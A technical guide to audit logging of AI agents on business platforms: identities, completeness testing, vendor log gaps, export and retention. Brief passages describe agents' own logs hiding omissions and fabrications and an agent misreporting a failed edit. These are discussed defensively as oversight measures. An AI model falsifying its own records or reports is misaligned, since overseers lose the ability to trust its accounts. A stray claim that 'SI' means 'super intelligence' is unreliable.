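| Shared service account | A program with this account's credential acted | Little, though replacing the credential affects every agent that uses it | The agents look alike, and the delegator is missing |
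| One identity per agent | This agent's credential made the request | Someone has to create, review and remove each identity | The delegator is missing unless another record supplies it |
| Delegated token | This agent's credential made the request for this person | An identity for each agent, an authorization server that supports delegation and platforms that read the claims | One link drops a name, or the platform logs only the subject |

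Delegated tokens provide the best evidence, but the agent's software, the authorization server and the platform must all support them. If any of them doesn't, one identity per agent is a good second choice. A company can usually replace a shared account with separate ones without waiting for a new standard. It then has to find the delegator in the agent's transcript or telemetry, so it should make sure those records exist and can be matched to the platform's events.

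An agent that uses its own identity can also have wider access than the person asking. An employee who can't open the payroll file may be able to get its contents from an agent that can. The log would show that the agent opened the file, but not which employee saw the figures.

Separate identities take more work to manage as the number of agents grows. Microsoft warns that unused agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. Deleting an agent in Entra leaves its user account behind. The account can no longer sign in, but it isn't shown as disabled or deleted until an administrator removes it.

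A thief who copies any of these credentials can still send requests that look genuine. NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which requires the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. This makes a log entry better evidence of which agent acted. NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September.

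### Authorization and responsibility

A delegator's name shows whom the agent was acting for, but it doesn't prove that this person approved the particular action. They may have connected the agent months earlier, and an edit that follows a planted instruction uses the same token as one they requested. Datadog's `interactive` mode is stronger evidence because it means a user approved the action.

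Even a recorded approval may be weak evidence that a person meant to authorize an action. Fisher and Galluzzo compare agents' permission requests to attacks in which intruders send a user repeated sign-in prompts until the user accepts one. People who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. When an investigator is trying to determine whether an employee really authorized a deletion, it helps to know what the approval screen showed and how many similar requests the employee had approved that hour.

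A request doesn't show who decided that the company should have the agent, so the company needs a separate record of who is responsible for it. In Surapani and colleagues' model, the organization that configures an agent and provides its credentials takes on operational responsibility, while the user is the source of authority for a task. Someone inside the organization must still be accountable for each agent.

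Entra links people to an agent identity through three roles. Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Owners and managers are optional. An owner handles technical matters such as settings and credentials, and a manager is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy. Sponsors and owners can both disable an agent, for example during an incident, but a sponsor can't change its credentials.

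Requiring a sponsor for an agent doesn't guarantee that one person feels responsible for it. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Entra usually makes that employee the sponsor, even if they don't understand the role. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has sponsor rights. Companies can avoid much of this confusion by naming one primary sponsor and a deputy. They should also keep a history of sponsors, since an investigator needs to know who was responsible on the day of the incident.

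### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, is working on the same problems. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link agents to specific users and link each action to the agent that performed it. They also asked how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorization so that nobody can later deny the link. The first stage would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources.

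Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. Fisher and Galluzzo argue in their later blog post that each agent needs a unique identifier, its own credentials and its own permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. They think existing standards such as OAuth provide a good starting point.

The NCCoE's paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) favors short-lived identities tied to verifiable facts about the agent, such as a signature of its current code and model. An investigator could then tell which version of the agent was running. But a log might contain thousands of expired identifiers, so the company would have to record which agent each one belonged to and keep that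 record at least as long as the log.

NIST hasn't yet published the practice guide that the project is meant to produce. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, offers a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and the center is accepting feedback on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the page uses in place of AI.)

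## Testing whether the log is complete

If an administrator searches the audit log for pages that an agent deleted last month and finds none, either the agent deleted nothing or the platform didn't record the deletions. The log alone can't show which. To test whether the platform records deletions, someone has to make the agent delete a page and then look for the event.

Protecting a log against later changes doesn't show that it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that if the company keeping the log leaves out an action, every signature still verifies, because the omission changes none of the signed entries. The paper also points out that one authentic event, together with a full record of the agent's permissions, can show that the agent broke a rule, but the absence of such an event from the log can't show that the agent followed the rules.

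A test should score both whether the log records the relevant actions and whether each event has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls these measures Action Coverage Rate and Record Fidelity. If an agent queries a database and the log includes the call but not the query or the data it returned, the log has good coverage but poor fidelity.

### Running the test

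Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of this kind. In August 2025 the researchers tested whether Copilot Studio produced the administrative events that Microsoft documents. They created an agent, changed its authentication and telemetry settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes they found only two kinds of event in Microsoft's log, and after 24 hours nothing more had appeared. Four documented event types were missing, one for each change made after the agent was created. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users without the change being logged.

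The same method works for what agents do to pages, files and customer records:

1. List every route by which each agent can act.
2. Create test objects with distinctive names, such as a page called "LOGTEST-017", and note their identifiers, because some logs omit names.
3. Have the agent read, edit, move, export and delete these objects through each route. Write down the time, the account and the event that should appear.
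4. Wait until the vendor's stated delay has passed.
5. Match each action to an event and check the fields.
6. Repeat the test after product updates.

The list of routes takes the most care. An employee may be able to reach the same agent through a chat page, a side panel, a phone or a schedule, and the log may treat two of these differently, as Datadog's audit log does with the full page and the inline panel of Bits Chat. An agent that uses MCP for one employee may use an API key for another. The list should also include anything the agent could do but isn't supposed to, since investigators will search for those actions.

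Performing each action by hand as well helps to explain missing entries. If a deletion made by hand appears in the log but the agent's doesn't, the cause is probably the route the agent used to act, not the tester's search of the log. The tester should also check on the platform that each action took effect, because an agent may report success for an edit that failed.

A tester who searches a log too early will report delayed events as missing, and delays vary widely. Events appear in Anthropic's Activity Feed within a minute, and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives a typical delay of minutes for transcripts. Datadog Security Labs allowed a full day for events to appear in Microsoft's log. The search should start in the platform's own log, because a SIEM may lack events that the platform recorded. Graslie (2026) warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* that nothing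 in the collected Microsoft 365 data signals such a gap.

When matching the list of test actions to the log, the tester should count actions rather than events, since one action can produce several events. An edit passes only if at least one event has the right page, agent and delegator. The tester's own list matters because the vendor may not provide a total to compare with. For example, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that the Compliance API's list endpoints return neither a total count nor a checksum.

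Repeating the test matters because fixes don't always last. Microsoft fixed the logging of four types of Copilot Studio events, and Datadog Security Labs confirmed in October 2025 that all four appeared. By November 13, two were missing again. In January one of those two appeared some of the time, and in March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. For a fifth type that the researchers had reported, Microsoft concluded that the log was working as intended and changed the documentation. Customers often don't know when a vendor has updated a hosted product, so testing monthly is safer than waiting for an announcement.

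### What a clean result proves

Suppose the log misses a fraction *p* of an agent's actions, and each test action has the same independent chance of going missing. The probability that all *n* test actions appear is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the missing rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 60 test actions and none missing, the bound is 4.9%. If the log lost 4.9% of actions, all 60 test actions would appear in it only one time in twenty, and less often if the loss rate were higher.

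| Test actions, none missing | Upper bound on the missing rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 actions is missing from the log, the bound rises to 7.7%. The reason it's missing then matters more than the rate, so the tester should repeat that action until it's clear how it differs from the ones that were logged.

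The 1% bound for 300 clean tests applies only to the mix of routes tested. If an administrator runs 30 tests on each of ten routes, the bound holds for traffic split equally among them. Each route has only 30 clean tests, so the bound for any single route is 9.5%. If the agent takes 90% of its real actions through one of those routes, the log could be missing about 8.6% of all the agent's actions because of losses on that route alone, and all 300 tests could still come out clean.

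Even the 9.5% bound is slightly too low when applied to all ten routes together. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong can reach 40%. An administrator who wants 95% confidence in all ten at once has to accept a bound of 16.2% for each. Lowering the bound to 1% for every route, with 95% confidence in each route separately, takes 300 tests per route, or 3,000 in all.

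Running more tests on the listed routes can't show whether the log records events from a route that isn't on the list. If the agent also runs on a schedule that nobody wrote down, the log could lose every event from those runs and the 300 results would be the same.

The assumption that tests are independent may also be wrong. Many logging faults are constant, so a certain action through a certain route never produces an event. One test finds such a fault, and repeating the same edit 60 times adds almost nothing. Other faults are intermittent, like the later ones in Copilot Studio, and finding them takes repeated tests. If an event is missing 10% of the time, 29 tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one gap. Faults may also appear only under heavy load, in which case 300 tests run when load is light are little better than one.

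A sensible plan is therefore to try every combination of route and action once, then use the remaining tests to repeat the few combinations that could do the most damage, such as exports and deletions, at different times and on different days. An agent can do most of this work, so a few hundred tests take little human effort. A separate script should compare the tests with the log entries, so that the agent isn't checking the record of its own actions.

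### The 2025 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025, Copilot could in some circumstances use a file's contents without the audit log identifying the file. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, the fault was discovered by chance. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, reported it to Microsoft.

The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* dates the fix to August 17, 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but chose not to notify customers and did not assign a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws. Korman made the flaw public himself. A company that relied on vendor notices and CVE lists would have had no reason to doubt that its log was complete.

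Accounts of the fault differ on what was missing. The incident database describes file access with no log entry. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a logged event that lacked the file's name. A missing name would be harder to notice than a missing entry, because a test that only counted events would have passed. Office 365 for IT Pros also retested Copilot after the fix and found the files listed in the audit record. One clean result is decent evidence that a constant fault is gone, but very weak evidence that an intermittent one is.

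The date of the fix shows when the fault ended but not when it began, so any Copilot record from before August 17, 2025 may omit files that Copilot accessed. Suppose a company is investigating whether a former employee used Copilot to read a confidential contract in June 2025. An event that lists the contract still shows that Copilot accessed it, but the absence of such an event is only weak evidence that it didn't. A report that cites this absence as evidence of innocence should mention the fault.

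Most companies can no longer check whether their logs from the period of the fault are complete. According to Topedia, Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 with an E5 license, so those records survive mainly where a company kept its own copy. A company with a copy should attach a note about the fault, since the people who remember it may have left by the time someone searches the records.

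### Claude Cowork before and after August 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture activity in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use files on an employee's computer. It told companies that needed audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work. The conversation history stayed on employees' computers, where administrators couldn't export it centrally. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Cowork's research preview to January 12, 2026, its general release on the desktop to April 9, and its release on web and mobile to July 7.

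On August 3, the Compliance API began returning transcripts of Cowork sessions started on the web or a phone, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. On August 11, it added sessions on users' machines, both from Cowork and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both additions were in beta until August 26. From Cowork's general release in April until August 11, companies could therefore run it on employees' computers for four months with no transcript in the Compliance API. An administrator who searched there in May would have found no Cowork sessions, even if employees had used Cowork heavily.

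Along with the transcript described earlier, a session record now gives the user, organization, product and session times. For a scheduled Cowork task that runs in the cloud, the record identifies the agent and usually the person who started the run, but not the task's name or schedule. Transcripts omit the definitions of the tools available to Claude, so an investigator can see which tools Claude used but not which others it could have used.

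How an employee signs in and where a session runs determine whether there is a transcript at all:

| Session | Transcript in the Compliance API |
|---|---|
| Cowork on a user's machine | Since August 11, 2026 |
| Cowork started on the web or a phone | Since August 3, 2026 |
| Claude Code on a user's machine, signed in with the company's Enterprise account | Since August 11, 2026 |
| Claude Code with an API key from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers | No |
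| Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | No |
| Claude Code cloud sessions, including routines that run there | No |
| Sessions on a user's machine under zero data retention | No |

A programmer can give Claude Code the same task twice in one terminal, once under the company account and once with an API key, and only the first run leaves a transcript. A completeness test should therefore treat the account and the API key as separate routes.

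Coverage also excludes sessions that ended before capture began for an organization. Anthropic records Activity Feed events and sessions on users' machines only while the Compliance API is on, and it warns customers that they can't fill such gaps later. Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, concerns only the Compliance API, so a company that relies on the exported audit log or on data exports still has to test whether Cowork appears there.

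If a message's content is unavailable, the transcript includes a reason, such as `client_aborted` when the user's software closed the connection before Claude finished. Anthropic also uses the label `not_captured` for content that exists but that its data policies withhold. A request for a session on a user's machine can return a 404 ("not found") error because the session never existed, it belongs to an organization the key can't read, zero data retention applied to it, or its records have expired. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the error alone that there was no session.

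### Where the event is generated

A log event can come from the service that holds the data, the agent's own software, or a gateway between them. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes logging built into an agent's runtime from logging that intercepts calls at an outer boundary, such as a tool or a gateway. Each source typically leaves out different information, so knowing the source helps testers decide which tests to run first.

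The data service is the best place to record changes, because every program that edits a page has to go through it. It will record edits even by an agent that nobody in the company knew about, but it usually can't record the prompt, and it may log the agent under an employee's name. Reads are less likely to be logged than edits. If an assistant answers from a search index or a saved copy, it may never open the original file, so the file service has no read to log. A tester should ask the agent a question that only the test file can answer and check whether a read event appears.

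The agent's own software has the most context, but its records are also the easiest to lose. Microsoft generates an audit record when a user interacts with Copilot, but the record's list of files is accurate only if Copilot correctly reports what it read. The 2025 fault was in that reporting. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no telemetry until an administrator enters a destination. Current desktop versions then send only metadata by default, while some older ones also send prompts and responses. Employees with different versions or settings can therefore leave quite different records of the same task.

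An agent's software may also fail to detect its own omissions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links entries so that later edits can be detected, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

A gateway is independent of the agent and can record calls to many platforms in one format. It misses activity that bypasses it, including the work of built-in agents. It may also record a request but not whether the platform carried it out. Many gateways keep working when their logging fails. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) gives several examples. The builders of one gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue silently lost data in production. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that decides whether to allow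 requests, holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest when the buffer fills. Another system refuses a tool call if it can't reach a decision, but writes its audit record only after returning the decision, so a crash in between could leave an allowed action with no record. To find faults like these, a tester has to overload the logging service or switch it off while the agent is working.

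| Where the event is generated | What it records well | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data service | Changes by any program, known or unknown | Prompts, the agent's identity, reads from an index or saved copy |
| Agent's own software | Prompts, tool calls, approvals | Anything the software fails to report, and sessions with other versions or settings |
| Gateway | Calls from many agents in one format | Built-in agents, traffic that bypasses it, events during overload |

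Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines much as a gateway would, by recording each request when it reaches the Claude API, and installs nothing on the device. If Claude runs a script that edits twenty pages, the transcript contains the command and any output the script returned to Claude. The twenty edits should be in the platform's audit log, under the name attached to the script's key.

Two logs from different positions can also help estimate how many actions both missed. Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they never caught, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to agents. In the simplest version, suppose telemetry contains 80 edits, a gateway's log contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The gateway recorded 48 of the 80 edits in the telemetry, or 60%. If its 60 edits are also 60% of all edits, the total is 100.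 The two logs together contain 92, so about eight edits are in neither. The estimate depends on the logs failing independently. If one outage affects both, they will overlap more than independent logs would, and the estimate will be too low.

The experiment shows how much depends on the choice of logs. On a test system that lost records by itself, the method's interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs when it could also use a record of the end state. With two telemetry logs alone, it did so in only 10 of the same 277 runs. (The study had planned 300 runs and set 23 aside because of integrity problems.)

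On a SaaS platform, the content itself, including page versions, the file list and the trash, is the closest thing to an end-state record. An administrator can sample pages that changed last week and check that the log has an event for each change, which tests the log on real work as well as staged actions. Reading a page doesn't change the content, so only a test with a known action is likely to reveal an unlogged read.

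## Exporting the log and keeping it

The vendor stores the audit log on its own servers and may delete events after as little as 30 days. A company that wants to search older events, or compare them with events from other platforms, has to copy them before they are deleted. An administrator can download a file by hand, a program can fetch new events from an API, or the platform can stream events to a SIEM as they occur.

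| Route | Delay | Completeness | Effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File export by hand | Days or weeks, depending on how often someone does it | Whatever the vendor still has and the filters let through | No setup, but some work every time | Nobody exports before the vendor deletes the oldest events |
| Program that fetches from an API | Minutes to a day | Good, if the program handles pages and late events correctly | Some programming, then maintenance | The program stops or skips a page, and nobody notices |
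| Stream to a SIEM | Seconds to minutes | Only events from after activation, and only the types the vendor streams | A receiver that is always available | The receiver is down for longer than the vendor keeps trying |

Some platforms offer no log export. The AI company Mistral gives Enterprise customers an audit log by default but lists the lack of export as one of the log's limitations. Administrators can search and filter the log in the admin panel, but they can't send it to a SIEM. A company that needs its own copy of the log should check that a platform offers export before signing a contract.

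### Downloading a file

An owner of a Claude Enterprise organization can export the past 180 days of the audit log. Anthropic gathers the events, which can take a while, and emails the owner a download link that works for 24 hours. If nobody downloads the file in that time, someone has to start the export again. A company that exports the log every six months will lose one to four days of events each time, because six months last 181 to 184 days. Companies that manage their own encryption keys can't export the log this way and have to use the Compliance API instead.

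Notion keeps 365 days of events and exports them as a CSV file. The file leaves out the two hours before the export, so an administrator handling an incident has to export again later to get the most recent events. It also contains only the events that match the current filters. If an administrator has filtered the log to one agent and forgets to clear the filter, the file will look like a complete log but cover only that agent.

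PingOne, Ping Identity's sign-in service, makes the last 14 days of events available immediately. For older events, up to 730 days back, an administrator has to request the data in blocks of at most 14 days. Ping Identity takes 2 to 24 hours to prepare each block and accepts only one request at a time. An investigator who needs the last 90 days has to make six requests, which take between 12 hours and six days in total. The full two years would take 52 requests and up to 52 days. The investigator also has to save each block within 14 days of requesting it, because it is then no longer available.

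Manual export is adequate for a small company that wants an archive, or for an investigation that needs one file. It is unsuitable for alerts because an event can be a month old before anyone sees it outside the platform's own log view.

### Fetching events with a program

Log APIs return events in pages, because a day's events may not fit in one response. Anthropic's Activity Feed returns up to 5,000 events per page along with cursors, strings that mark positions in the feed. To fetch new events, a program sends the cursor it saved last time, stores the page it receives and repeats the request with the new cursor. When the `has_more` field is `false`, the program has caught up and can save its cursor for the next run.

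If the program saves the new cursor first and crashes before storing the page, the next run will start after that page, and up to 5,000 events will be missing from the company's copy. If it stores the page first and crashes before saving the cursor, it will fetch the same page twice. The duplicates are harmless because every event has an ID, so the program can discard events it already has. Anthropic describes the feed's delivery as "at-least-once", meaning that a correct program gets every event but may get some more than once.

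The Activity Feed lists the newest events first, so the cursor parameter `after_id` leads to older events, and a program has to use `before_id` to get newer ones. Anthropic's list of chats has the opposite order, so a developer who reuses code written for chats could page backward through the feed and never receive a new event.

A program can also request events by time window instead of using a cursor, which is simpler but can miss events that become available late. Suppose an agent deletes a page at 09:59:40, but the event becomes available only at 10:00:30. A program that fetches the 09:00 to 10:00 window at 10:00:05 won't receive the event, and later requests won't return it either because the next window starts at 10:00.

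Anthropic recommends ending each window at least one minute in the past, since events can take that long to become available. To catch events that take longer, each window should overlap the previous one by a few minutes, or the program should query older windows again periodically. In the example, a second window from 09:55 to 11:00 would include the deletion. It would also return five minutes of events that the program already has, which it can discard by ID. Anthropic gives this warning only for time windows, but a late event could also fall behind a saved cursor, because the feed is sorted by when events occurred. A daily check of the previous day's events is a sensible precaution with either method.

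Microsoft's log API avoids this problem because its time windows refer to when a batch of events became available, according to Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API reference*. Consecutive windows therefore include late events without overlapping. But a batch can contain events older than those in earlier batches, so a SIEM rule that checks only events from the past hour will miss a deletion that arrives five hours late, even though the deletion is now in the SIEM. Such a delay is realistic, since *Audit and Logging*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, gives a range of 30 minutes to 24 hours before a Microsoft 365 event appears in the audit search. Some of Microsoft's other security feeds have late data too. Secureworks, a security company, queries Microsoft's security alerts in near real time and then again with a lag of, for example, 250 minutes, according to its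 *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability*.

The first batch can take up to 12 hours to appear after a company subscribes to Microsoft's feed. A request that covers more than 24 hours may return partial results, so a program that has been down for three days should catch up one day at a time. The API can't supply content more than seven days old. A 2020 thread on Elastic's user forum, *Filebeat*, quotes the error Microsoft returns for such content, which the person who started the thread still got after reinstalling the log collector. If an administrator stops the subscription and restarts it later, the API won't return the events from the period in between.

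OpenAI publishes logs as files that each cover a period of time. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024, updated December 2025) describes the files as immutable and available within minutes. OpenAI keeps them for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. Each type of event has its own files, so a company that fetches only the sign-in log will have no record of what the agents did. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a data-transfer service, lists separate logs for sign-ins, conversation messages, custom agents and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

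OpenAI (2025) provides a sample script that downloads one type of log from a given starting time. The example commands start one day in the past. If a company schedules that command daily and Tuesday's run fails, Wednesday's run will start from Tuesday and miss the logs from the 24 hours before that. The script prints the time it has reached but doesn't save it, so the company should store that time and start the next run from there.

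The program should keep a record of each run, whichever API it uses. Anthropic suggests noting the starting and final cursors, the number of events, the time of the run and the last request's ID. An investigator can use these notes months later to tell a day without agent activity from a day when the program didn't run.

### Receiving a stream

GitHub's stream sends events as compressed files, starting when an administrator turns it on. Earlier events have to be retrieved separately. Like Anthropic, GitHub may deliver an event more than once, so the receiver has to remove duplicates.

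Notion sends each event to a webhook and retries up to seven times over about 24 hours if the receiver doesn't accept it. If the receiver fails at 18:00 on Friday and works again at 09:00 on Monday, Notion will have stopped retrying events from before about 09:00 on Sunday, so roughly 39 hours of events never reach the SIEM. An administrator can recover them with a CSV export, but someone has to notice the gap first and then convert the file to the format of the streamed events.

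Notion allows only one webhook per workspace, so a company that wants its events in both a SIEM and a long-term archive has to receive them once and forward a copy. The organization events missing from the stream include changes to sign-in rules, the list of permitted IP addresses and the tokens for Notion's admin APIs. Creating a powerful admin token therefore leaves no event in the SIEM. An administrator should regularly export the organization log by hand, or at least review it.

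Microsoft's webhook only notifies the program that a batch is ready, and the program still has to fetch it. Microsoft may disable the webhook after repeated failures, but the program can still fetch batches from the API while its subscription is active. The program should therefore check for new batches regularly, even when no notification arrives.

The time available to repair an export before it loses events varies a great deal:

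| Export | Time to repair it | Where older events may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Notion's stream | About 24 hours | Notion's own log, for 365 days |
| GitHub's stream | Up to seven days | GitHub's own log, for 180 days |
| Microsoft's log API | Seven days | Purview's audit search, usually for at least 180 days |
| OpenAI's log files | 30 days | Only in copies the customer has made |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Six years | Only in copies the customer has made |

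### An alarm for silence

When an export breaks, the gap in the exported log often looks like a period of low activity. GitHub tests every stream once a day and emails the enterprise's owners if one is misconfigured. GitHub's *Audit Log Streaming Health Check is Generally Available* (2024) says the owners then have six days to fix the problem before GitHub starts dropping events. The email may not reach the people who run the SIEM, so the owners should forward it automatically.

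Companies also need their own alarm for when the feed goes silent, and it is difficult to decide how long a silence should trigger it. If events arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of receiving none for *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). A feed that averages two events an hour has a 13.5% chance of being silent in any given hour, so an alarm set to one hour would often go off when nothing is wrong. After three and a half hours the chance is about 0.1%, and an alarm is reasonable. A feed with thousands of events an hour justifies an alarm within minutes. Agents are less active at night and on weekends, so the threshold has to vary with the time of day and the day of the week.

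It's easier to produce an event on purpose. A script can edit a test page every 15 minutes, and another program can raise an alarm if the event doesn't reach the SIEM within the usual delay. This tests the whole path from the platform to the SIEM. The alarm should run outside the SIEM, which can't raise one when it's down. Anthropic's Activity Feed doesn't need a script to create test events, because every request to the Compliance API produces a `compliance_api_accessed` event. If a program fetches the feed every five minutes and doesn't find its earlier requests, something is wrong.

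A busy feed can still be missing one type of event. In Copilot Studio, two types disappeared while others kept arriving. The company should therefore count events by agent and type and compare the counts with previous weeks. A sudden stop may have an innocent explanation, or it may be deliberate, for example if someone turned off the Compliance API in the Claude Console. Anthropic still records that change and who made it.

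### Common formats and what they lose

Vendors use different names for the same fields, so companies often convert events to a common format before searching them. One such format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), sorts security events into classes and gives the fields in each class standard names, so one search can cover several platforms.

A conversion works only for events that have a matching class. AWS can fetch GitHub's audit log and convert it to OCSF version 1.5.0, but only for GitHub actions that map to supported classes, according to its *Source configuration for GitHub Audit Log*. An agent's more unusual actions may have no match, in which case a search of the converted events won't find them.

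Conversion can also remove the fields that identify an agent. Suppose a simple converter copies only the action and the user from an event in GitHub's log:

| GitHub's field | What it contains | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | `pull_request.create` | Create |
| `user` | The employee who started the agent | The employee, as the actor |
| `actor_is_agent` | `true` | Missing |
| `agent_session_id` | The agent's session | Missing |

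The converted event makes it look as if the employee proposed the code change personally. GitHub had recorded the agent correctly, but the company's own software discarded that information. Conversion can also drop items from a list. A single Copilot record in Purview can include 20 files, but a converter with room for one object may keep only the first.

OpenTelemetry, which GitHub's Copilot and Claude Cowork can use for telemetry, has naming rules for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation such as a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent. These rules help compare agents from different vendors, but they apply to the agents' telemetry, not to the platforms' audit logs.

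The rules are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, one of which replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A SIEM rule that searches for the old name will find nothing after an update, with no error message. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, reports that the rules now have their own repository and are still in development. Companies should record which version each agent uses and test their SIEM rules when it changes.

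The best protection against conversion errors is to keep the original event as well as the converted one. If the converter drops the agent's name, the company can fix the converter and convert the old events again. Anthropic also advises that programs pass on event types they don't recognize, because it adds new ones. A converter that rejects unknown types would discard events about a new agent feature when the company knows least about that feature.

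### How much storage a log needs

Suppose a company has 200 agents that each produce 1,500 events a day, or 300,000 events in total. An event with only metadata typically takes 1.5 KB, so a log of these events grows by 450 MB a day. Transcripts take far more space because they include the text the agent read and wrote. At an average of 40 KB per event, the same activity produces 12 GB a day.

| | Size of an event | Per day | Per year | Over six years |
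|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 1.5 KB | 450 MB | 164 GB | 986 GB |
| With transcripts | 40 KB | 12 GB | 4.4 TB | 26 TB |

A year of metadata fits on a laptop, so storage is rarely a good reason to delete it early. However, SIEM vendors often charge by volume, so 4.4 TB a year can be expensive. A common arrangement is to send the metadata to the SIEM and keep transcripts in cheaper storage, with an identifier that links the two.

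The 40 KB figure is plausible for transcripts under Anthropic's default limit of 10,000 bytes per tool input or text result. A tool call with one input and three results, all at the limit, comes to 40 KB. If the company asks for the longer version and 1% of events grow to 1 MB, those 3,000 events add 3 GB a day, or about 1.1 TB a year.

How the agent's software saves a conversation can affect storage size even more. At each step, an agent typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. Suppose a session has 50 steps and each adds 2 KB of text. Saving only the new text takes 100 KB. Saving every request in full takes 2 KB for the first, 4 KB for the second and so on, or 2,550 KB in total, about 25 times as much. A company should therefore measure a day of real records before it buys storage or decides that transcripts cost too much.

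### How long to keep the log

Retention has to cover the time between the start of an incident and its discovery, some earlier activity for comparison, and the investigation itself. Suppose an agent starts sending customer data to the wrong partner on January 20, and the partner reports it 238 days later, on September 15. With 30 days of earlier activity and 60 days for the investigation, the company needs 328 days of events. If it had kept only 180 days, its log on September 15 would start on March 19, and it could not find out how the problem began.

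A company can estimate the delay from its own past incidents, such as the longest time it took to discover a wrongly shared folder. Without that history, a year is a reasonable minimum for keeping metadata, which costs little to store. Transcripts contain more confidential text, so a company may want to delete them sooner, though older incidents will then be harder to explain.

Vendors often keep audit records for too short a time, or extend retention for only some of them. With an E5 license, one of the more expensive plans, Microsoft Purview by default keeps records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra for a year instead of the usual 180 days. Copilot's records belong to a separate category and are kept for only 180 days unless the company creates its own retention policy. Eight months after an incident, an investigator might find the SharePoint event for a file but not the Copilot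 record showing that an AI had used it.

A custom policy can extend retention to a year, or to as much as ten years with an additional license. The license has to belong to the user whose action produced the record. Records of guests and of employees on cheaper plans are kept for 180 days. The rule is written for users, so a company should ask Microsoft how it applies to an agent with its own account, which may have no license. A new policy doesn't change the expiry date of existing records, so after an incident is discovered, someone has to export those records to keep them past that date.

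Microsoft includes the records of its own AI products, such as Copilot and agents built in Copilot Studio, in its ordinary audit service. For other companies' AI applications, it charges by the record, keeps the records for 180 days and requires the customer to link an Azure subscription. Rudra Mitra (2025) gave the price as $15 per million records in *New Purview pricing options for protecting AI apps and agents*. If each of the 300,000 daily events in the earlier example counted as one record, the company would pay about $1,640 a year. However, the charges cover records of users' interactions with an application, so an agent that makes many tool calls in response to one prompt may well produce fewer billable records than events.

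Anthropic keeps Activity Feed events for six years, but it keeps chats, files and projects for as long as the customer's retention settings specify. If an employee deletes a chat, its text is gone even though the Compliance API still lists the chat. A company that needs the text has to copy it before the chat is deleted.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and in assessing people's credit. An agent that ranks job applicants probably falls into this category, but one that only changes launch dates on project pages is unlikely to.

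Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the companies that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A customer controls an exported copy of a log, but may not control a log that exists only on a SaaS vendor's servers.

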